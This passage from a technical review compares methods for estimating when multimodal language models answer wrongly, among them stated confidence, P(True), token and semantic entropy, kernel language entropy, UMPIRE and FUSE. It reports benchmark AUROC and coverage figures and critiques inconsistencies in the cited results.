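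In work on text-only models, *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates whether the model will solve the question, from confidence after answering, which estimates whether the answer it gave is correct. Confidence before reasoning is enough to send difficult questions to a person, but it cannot catch a slip on an easy question or help a user choose between two answers to the same question.

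The DynaMath test in the previous section showed that VL-Calibration's confidence depends on whether there is an image. But the model also wrote a new trajectory for each question without an image, so the missing image could have lowered confidence directly or by changing the trajectory. Researchers could separate these two effects by removing the image while keeping the original trajectory.

Results on other questions favour the explanation based on difficulty. Six of the ten benchmarks are sets of mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues also tested the models on MM-Vet and GQA, which contain more general questions about images.

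| Benchmark | Model | AUROC | ECE | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.629 | 0.405 | 0.053 |
| MM-Vet | VL-Calibration 8B | 0.627 | 0.344 | 0.010 |
| GQA | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.610 | 0.338 | 0.145 |
| GQA | VL-Calibration 8B | 0.600 | 0.246 | 0.011 |

Here training improved ECE but not AUROC, and stated confidence almost stopped responding to planted errors. One would expect this if the model had learned which mathematics problems it tends to get wrong and had otherwise become generally less confident. At 4B, AUROC again hardly changed, but ECE got slightly worse.

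The experiments have other limits. The inserted text came from different models, and how much this affects confidence is unclear. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that text-only models are more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user, so the apparent source of a text can affect confidence as well as its content. The models in the main comparison are also small and belong to one family. InternVL3.5 8B had similarly low scores (0.046 for TGS-self and 0.069 for TGS-pair), but its language model is also from the Qwen3 family.

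Even so, the planted errors show that these models' confidence responds only weakly to mistakes in their own trajectories, and that a stronger response does not explain VL-Calibration's much lower ECE. These results do not show that the trajectory has no effect, or that larger models behave the same way. A more direct test would have a model answer the same question many times and measure AUROC among those answers alone. The AUROC would be 0.5 if confidence depended only on the question and the image.

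## Comparing and combining the signals

Stated confidence responds only weakly to errors in a model's own text, so developers have reason to consider signals that don't require the model to rate itself. Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times.

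### Token entropy

At each position in an answer, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. It is zero if one token has all the probability and 0.69 if two tokens have 50% each. The software then takes the average or the maximum over the answer's tokens. The maximum worked better in Seifi and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the most uncertain token carries most of the information.

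Entropy also depends on temperature, the number that divides the model's raw scores before the softmax. Seifi and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the output nearly deterministic. For short answers, maximum entropy had an AUROC of 0.62 at this temperature and 0.75 when they reran the model at a temperature of 1.

They attribute the difference to the low temperature, which pushes almost all entropies towards zero. Computing entropy after top-p filtering probably adds to the problem. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1. A temperature of 0.1 raises their ratio to the tenth power, so the first token gets 98%. The filter then discards the other token, and the entropy is exactly zero. An 80/20 split also ends up at zero, although its entropy at temperature 1 is 0.50, compared with 0.67 for the 60/40 split. For a one-token answer,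 a developer could avoid this without a second run by computing the entropy from the unfiltered scores.

### Semantic entropy

Suppose a model answers the question about the Tyne Bridge ten times at a temperature of 1.

| Meaning | Sampled answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | "1928" three times, "In 1928" twice, "It opened in 1928" once | 0.6 |
| 1932 | "1932" twice, "It opened in 1932" once | 0.3 |
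| 1931 | "1931" once | 0.1 |

The semantic entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.90. It can range from 0, if all ten answers mean the same thing, to 2.30, if all ten differ in meaning. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 1.70, so almost half of the 1.70 comes from differences in wording.

Seifi and colleagues used a text-only language model to judge whether one answer entails another, and they put two answers in the same group only if each entailed the other. They weighted the groups by the probabilities of their answers. The example uses simple counts instead, which work when a model's probabilities are unavailable.

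The score applies to the question, not to a particular answer, so it is 0.90 whether the system returns "1928" or "1932". It also misses errors that the model repeats. If the model mistakes the bridge for the one in Sydney and answers "1932" all ten times, the semantic entropy is zero.

Kernel language entropy replaces the groups with degrees of similarity. For each pair of answers, a matrix W records whether entailment holds in neither direction, one or both (0, 1 or 2). With D as the diagonal matrix of W's row sums, the method computes

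K = exp(−t(D − W))

and rescales K so that its eigenvalues λ add up to one. The score is −Σ λ log λ. Seifi and colleagues set t to 0.3.

Suppose five answers are "It opened in 1928" and five are "It opened in October 1928". The second wording entails the first, but the first does not entail the second, so semantic entropy puts them in two groups and gives 0.69. It gives the same value if five answers are "1928" and five are "1932". Kernel language entropy gives 0.61 for the two compatible wordings and 1.37 for the contradictory years.

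### Which signal ranks answers best

Seifi and colleagues tested these methods on open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the InternVL and Qwen-VL families. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was correct. The table gives AUROC by answer length. It also gives the number of times the multimodal model runs, including the run that produces the answer.

| Method | Cost | Short answers | Sentences | Long answers | Average | Average coverage at 20% risk |
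|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Abstention | 1 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| P(True) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

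Kernel language entropy had the highest average AUROC, but P(True) came within 0.03 of it with less than a fifth of the computation. The actual difference in computation is larger, because the table leaves out the calls to the language model that judges entailment, and a single question can take 90 of them. VL-Uncertainty, a variant of semantic entropy that blurs the image and rephrases the question between samples, had the same average AUROC as plain semantic entropy.

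The best evidence for the effect of answer length comes from MM-Vet. When models were asked for detailed answers instead of only the final answer, accuracy barely changed, but the AUROC of maximum token entropy fell from 0.74 to 0.57 and that of P(True) rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

In a short answer, the uncertain token is often the answer itself, but a long answer also contains tokens where the model is only choosing between phrasings. If each token has a 2% chance of being such a choice, 6% of three-token answers contain at least one, compared with 87% of 100-token answers. The maximum token uncertainty is then a poor indicator of whether a long answer is right. P(True) improves with length because a complete answer gives the model more to evaluate than a single word does.

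Semantic entropy has a different problem with multiple-choice questions. Ten samples fell into only 1.4 groups on average for ScienceQA and 2.3 for MMMU, so many questions had the same score of zero. When Seifi and colleagues ran these two benchmarks without the answer options, semantic entropy's AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.80 and maximum token entropy's rose from 0.76 to 0.79. The format therefore had less effect than the length of the answer.

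The result for sentences is less certain because it comes from one set of 200 questions. Seifi and colleagues suggest that P(True) and abstention work well on these questions because each concerns one fact, which a single verdict can cover.

**Model size.** P(True) was the only method that clearly improved with size. Its average AUROC was 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters, 0.71 for 7 or 8 billion and 0.75 for 26 to 72 billion. Kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. Across all benchmarks, P(True)'s lead among the four largest models comes from Qwen3-VL 32B, where it scored 0.75 against 0.68 for kernel language entropy. For the other three, kernel language entropy was equal or ahead by 0.01. On long answers alone, the largest models averaged 0.76 with P(True) and 0.72 with kernel language entropy.

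### Choosing the signal by answer length

Since the two methods suit answers of different lengths, Seifi and colleagues built a router that uses maximum token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(True) for longer ones. To put the two scores on one scale, the router converts each into a probability of error, using a labelled sample of up to 60 questions from each benchmark.

The router had an average AUROC of 0.74, the same as kernel language entropy, but needed 2 model runs instead of 11. In an optional third run, the model may abstain, and the router ranks questions on which the model abstains as the most uncertain. This raised AUROC to 0.79. Abstention is a poor signal by itself, but it identifies some errors that the other scores miss.

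Average coverage at 20% risk stayed at 0.48 with the extra run, because coverage depends on the answers at the top of the ranking and abstentions move answers to the bottom. Abstentions help more when a system has to flag wrong answers with a fixed threshold. The router with abstention correctly classified 74.6% of answers as right or wrong, compared with 70.2% for kernel language entropy. Flagging nothing would achieve 61.0%, the models' average accuracy.

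These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Seifi and colleagues chose the router's methods after seeing the results on the same benchmarks. One of the benchmarks, LLaVA-Bench, has only 60 questions, so the calibration sample can include all of them. The router also needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with many commercial models.

### Why no method is ready for safe deployment

Seifi and colleagues conclude that no method is ready for safe deployment, even if users accept one wrong answer in five. The table compares the best coverage of any single method with the maximum coverage a perfect ranking could achieve.

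| Answer length | Best coverage at 20% risk | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Sentence | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Long | 0.36 | 0.70 |

The methods fall short because they rank some wrong answers among the most certain. Converting their scores into better probabilities does not help, because it barely changes the order of the answers.

Coverage for short answers also varies widely around the average. With most methods, the models could answer at least 90% of ScienceQA questions, but they were already right on 84.9% of them, so answering every question would usually meet the limit. On MMMU, where accuracy was 45.8%, no method reached more than 20% coverage, although the ceiling is 57%. Coverage varied more between models (20% to 61%) than between methods (17% to 46%), whereas AUROC varied more between methods.

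### Joining token and stated confidence

The router uses one main score for each answer. Dang and colleagues instead combine token probabilities and stated confidence for every answer. Their method handles multiple-choice questions. It reads the probability of each option's label and also asks the model to state a probability for each option. For the option with the highest token probability, it then calculates five features:

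- the token probability p of that option
- its stated probability s
- the agreement between the two, exp(−(p − s)²/τ), where τ is a constant
- the gap between the two highest token probabilities
- the negative entropy of the token probabilities over the options

The method converts the first three features to log-odds, log(x/(1 − x)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1. A logistic regression, trained on questions with known answers, combines the features into a probability that the answer is correct. Its weights cannot be negative, so a higher value of any feature never lowers that probability. Finally, the method shifts all the log-odds by the same amount until average confidence equals accuracy.

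Dang and colleagues report that combining the signals gives better calibration and error detection than using either alone. The method needs only one run, but it requires labelled examples and access to token probabilities.

Even with the restriction on the weights, higher stated confidence may not raise the combined score. If the token probability is 60% and the stated probability rises from 60% to 90%, the stated-confidence feature increases but the agreement between the two probabilities falls. Agreement is also at its maximum when both probabilities are equally low, which is little evidence that the answer is right.

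The final shift should have no effect on the training data, because a logistic regression with a free intercept already makes the average predicted probability equal to accuracy once training has converged. The shift therefore matters only on new data with a different accuracy, and the developer would need labelled answers from those data to measure that accuracy. It cannot improve AUROC, because it preserves the order of the answers.

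### The spread of answers inside the model

Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, measure the spread of sampled answers without a separate model to judge entailment. They sample k answers and take the answering model's own internal vector at the end of each one, rescaled to length one. The uncertainty score is

V = (1/2k) log det(ΦΦᵀ + εI) + (α/k) Σ (1 − pᵢ)

where the rows of Φ are the k vectors, pᵢ is the probability of answer i, and α sets the weight of the second term. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm defined when answers are identical.

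The determinant is the squared volume that the vectors span. Ignoring ε, it is about 0.02 for two vectors with a cosine of 0.99 and 0.96 for two with a cosine of 0.2. Answers with similar meanings should have similar vectors, which span little volume.

The second term estimates the probability that two sampled answers differ in wording. If the shares in the Tyne Bridge example were the true probabilities, the term would be 0.80, even though six of the ten answers agree on the year. The volume term can correct for this because it depends on how far apart the answers' meanings are. Lau and colleagues find that the probability term often accounts for much of the score's ability to separate right from wrong answers, while the volume term makes the score follow the error rate more closely.

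The method needs no component built for a particular type of input. Lau and colleagues report better error detection and calibration than earlier methods on questions about images, audio and video. They explicitly exclude errors that the model repeats in every sample, which semantic entropy also fails to catch.

### A probabilistic embedding as a prior

Zhang and Carlone (2026), in *FUSE*, combine the spread of sampled answers with a probabilistic embedding. Their paper, presented at the ICML conference, uses LLaVA-1.5 13B, a multimodal language model whose vision encoder comes from CLIP. They first add Gaussian-process embeddings to CLIP's image and text encoders, and summarise the variances for an image and a question in one number:

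s = (1/2D) [log det Σ(image) + log det Σ(text)]

where D is the number of dimensions. With independent dimensions, s is simply the average log-variance. They then assume that each question has an underlying level of uncertainty u, and that s gives a first estimate of it:

u ~ N(m₀, σ₀²), with m₀ = α₀ + β₀s

The other estimate comes from n sampled answers. Zhang and Carlone assume that the answers' internal vectors follow a Gaussian whose variance is proportional to eᵘ. They place the vectors in the rows of a matrix R and compute Ṽ = log det(RRᵀ). Raising u multiplies the n × n matrix RRᵀ by a factor of eᵘ and its determinant by eⁿᵘ. Taking the logarithm gives

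Ṽ = a + nu + noise

where a and the noise variance τ² follow from n and the length of the vectors. The value û = (Ṽ − a)/n is therefore an estimate of u with variance τ²/n².

Bayes' rule multiplies the two Gaussians. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the product is

−(u − m₀)²/(2σ₀²) − n²(u − û)²/(2τ²)

This is a quadratic function of u, so the result is again a Gaussian. Its variance and mean are

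σ² = 1 / (1/σ₀² + n²/τ²)

m = σ² (m₀/σ₀² + n²û/τ²)

The mean is a weighted average of the two estimates, with more weight on the one with the smaller variance. Suppose the embedding gives m₀ = 0 with a variance of 1. Ten sampled answers give Ṽ = 40, with a = 20 and τ² = 25. Then û = 2 with a variance of 0.25, so the sampled answers have four times the weight of the embedding. The mean is (0 × 1 + 2 × 4)/5 = 1.6, with a variance of 0.2. The final score is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

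In the actual experiments, the weights are far less balanced. Zhang and Carlone sampled 50 answers per question, and LLaVA-1.5 13B has internal vectors of 5,120 dimensions, so their formula gives τ² = 0.02, and n²/τ² is about 127,000. With a prior variance of 1, the embedding would have less than one hundred-thousandth of the weight. To get a tenth of the weight, it would have to predict u with a standard deviation of about 0.008. According to the published formulas, the combined score should therefore be almost the same as the score from the sampled answers alone.

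### Does ambiguity in the encoder predict wrong answers?

Zhang and Carlone tested the score on three sets of questions about photographs: VQAv2 (general questions), OKVQA (questions that need outside knowledge) and AdVQA (questions written to mislead models). The table gives AUROC for their method, parts of it and two competing methods.

| Method | VQAv2 | OKVQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding only | 0.322 | 0.230 | 0.283 |
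| Sampled answers only | 0.853 | 0.746 | 0.763 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.840 | 0.712 | 0.757 |
| UMPIRE | 0.862 | 0.750 | 0.773 |
| FUSE, mean only | 0.880 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| FUSE | 0.883 | 0.761 | 0.796 |

By itself, the embedding did worse than chance on all three datasets, tending to assign higher uncertainty to questions the model answered correctly than to those it got wrong. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.770 on OKVQA, higher than the full method's. However, when Zhang and Carlone group questions by embedding uncertainty, they report positive correlations, between 0.30 and 0.52, with the error rate. These results conflict, and the paper does not explain why.

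The link is likely to be weak. LLaVA uses CLIP's vision encoder but not its text encoder, so the variance of the question's embedding comes from a network that plays no part in the answer. CLIP's text encoder also learned from captions, and a question can fit many photographs yet have a clear answer for the one the model is given. ProLIP's image variances were also a poor warning of errors, since ImageNet images with high variance were easier to classify.

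FUSE nevertheless had a higher AUROC than sampled answers alone, by 0.015 to 0.033. This gain is hard to attribute to the embedding, given its tiny weight in the formulas. The formulas also imply that FUSE and its mean-only version should have identical AUROCs. The standard deviation σ depends only on the number of answers, the length of the vectors and σ₀, which are the same for every question, so adding a multiple of it cannot change how the questions are ranked. Yet the two AUROCs differ by 0.003 to 0.004, so either the software departs from the formulas or the results vary between runs.

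The area under the rejection-accuracy curve also depends only on order. For AdVQA, it was 0.793 with the full score and 0.769 with the mean alone. This difference of 0.024 is unexplained, and it is as large as FUSE's lead over UMPIRE on VQAv2 by the same measure (0.940 against 0.916).

The spread of sampled answers mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, although Zhang and Carlone call it epistemic and call the embedding's contribution aleatoric. An ambiguous question also produces varied answers, and the formula in the first section counts the randomness of a single fixed model as aleatoric.

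FUSE, too, can miss errors that the model repeats. The model consistently answered "1940" when asked what year an aircraft in a photograph was made. FUSE gave this answer an uncertainty of only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Zhang and Carlone identify the aircraft as a Junkers Ju 52/3m produced in 1930.

### Probabilistic embeddings and stated confidence on the same task

None of these four studies compares probabilistic embeddings with verbalised confidence on the same task. Seifi and colleagues test stated numbers, P(True) and abstention, but no probabilistic embeddings. Zhang and Carlone use a probabilistic embedding, but none of the seven methods they compare it with involves asking the model for its confidence. Zhang and Carlone's AUROCs for the embedding alone are not comparable with Seifi and colleagues' 0.60 for stated numbers, because the models and questions differ.

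A direct test could record both signals for the same images, questions and answers. It would need to compare each signal with whether the model's answer is correct and with whether people disagree about what the image or question means. If correctness were the only target, an embedding that detects ambiguity well could still look useless.
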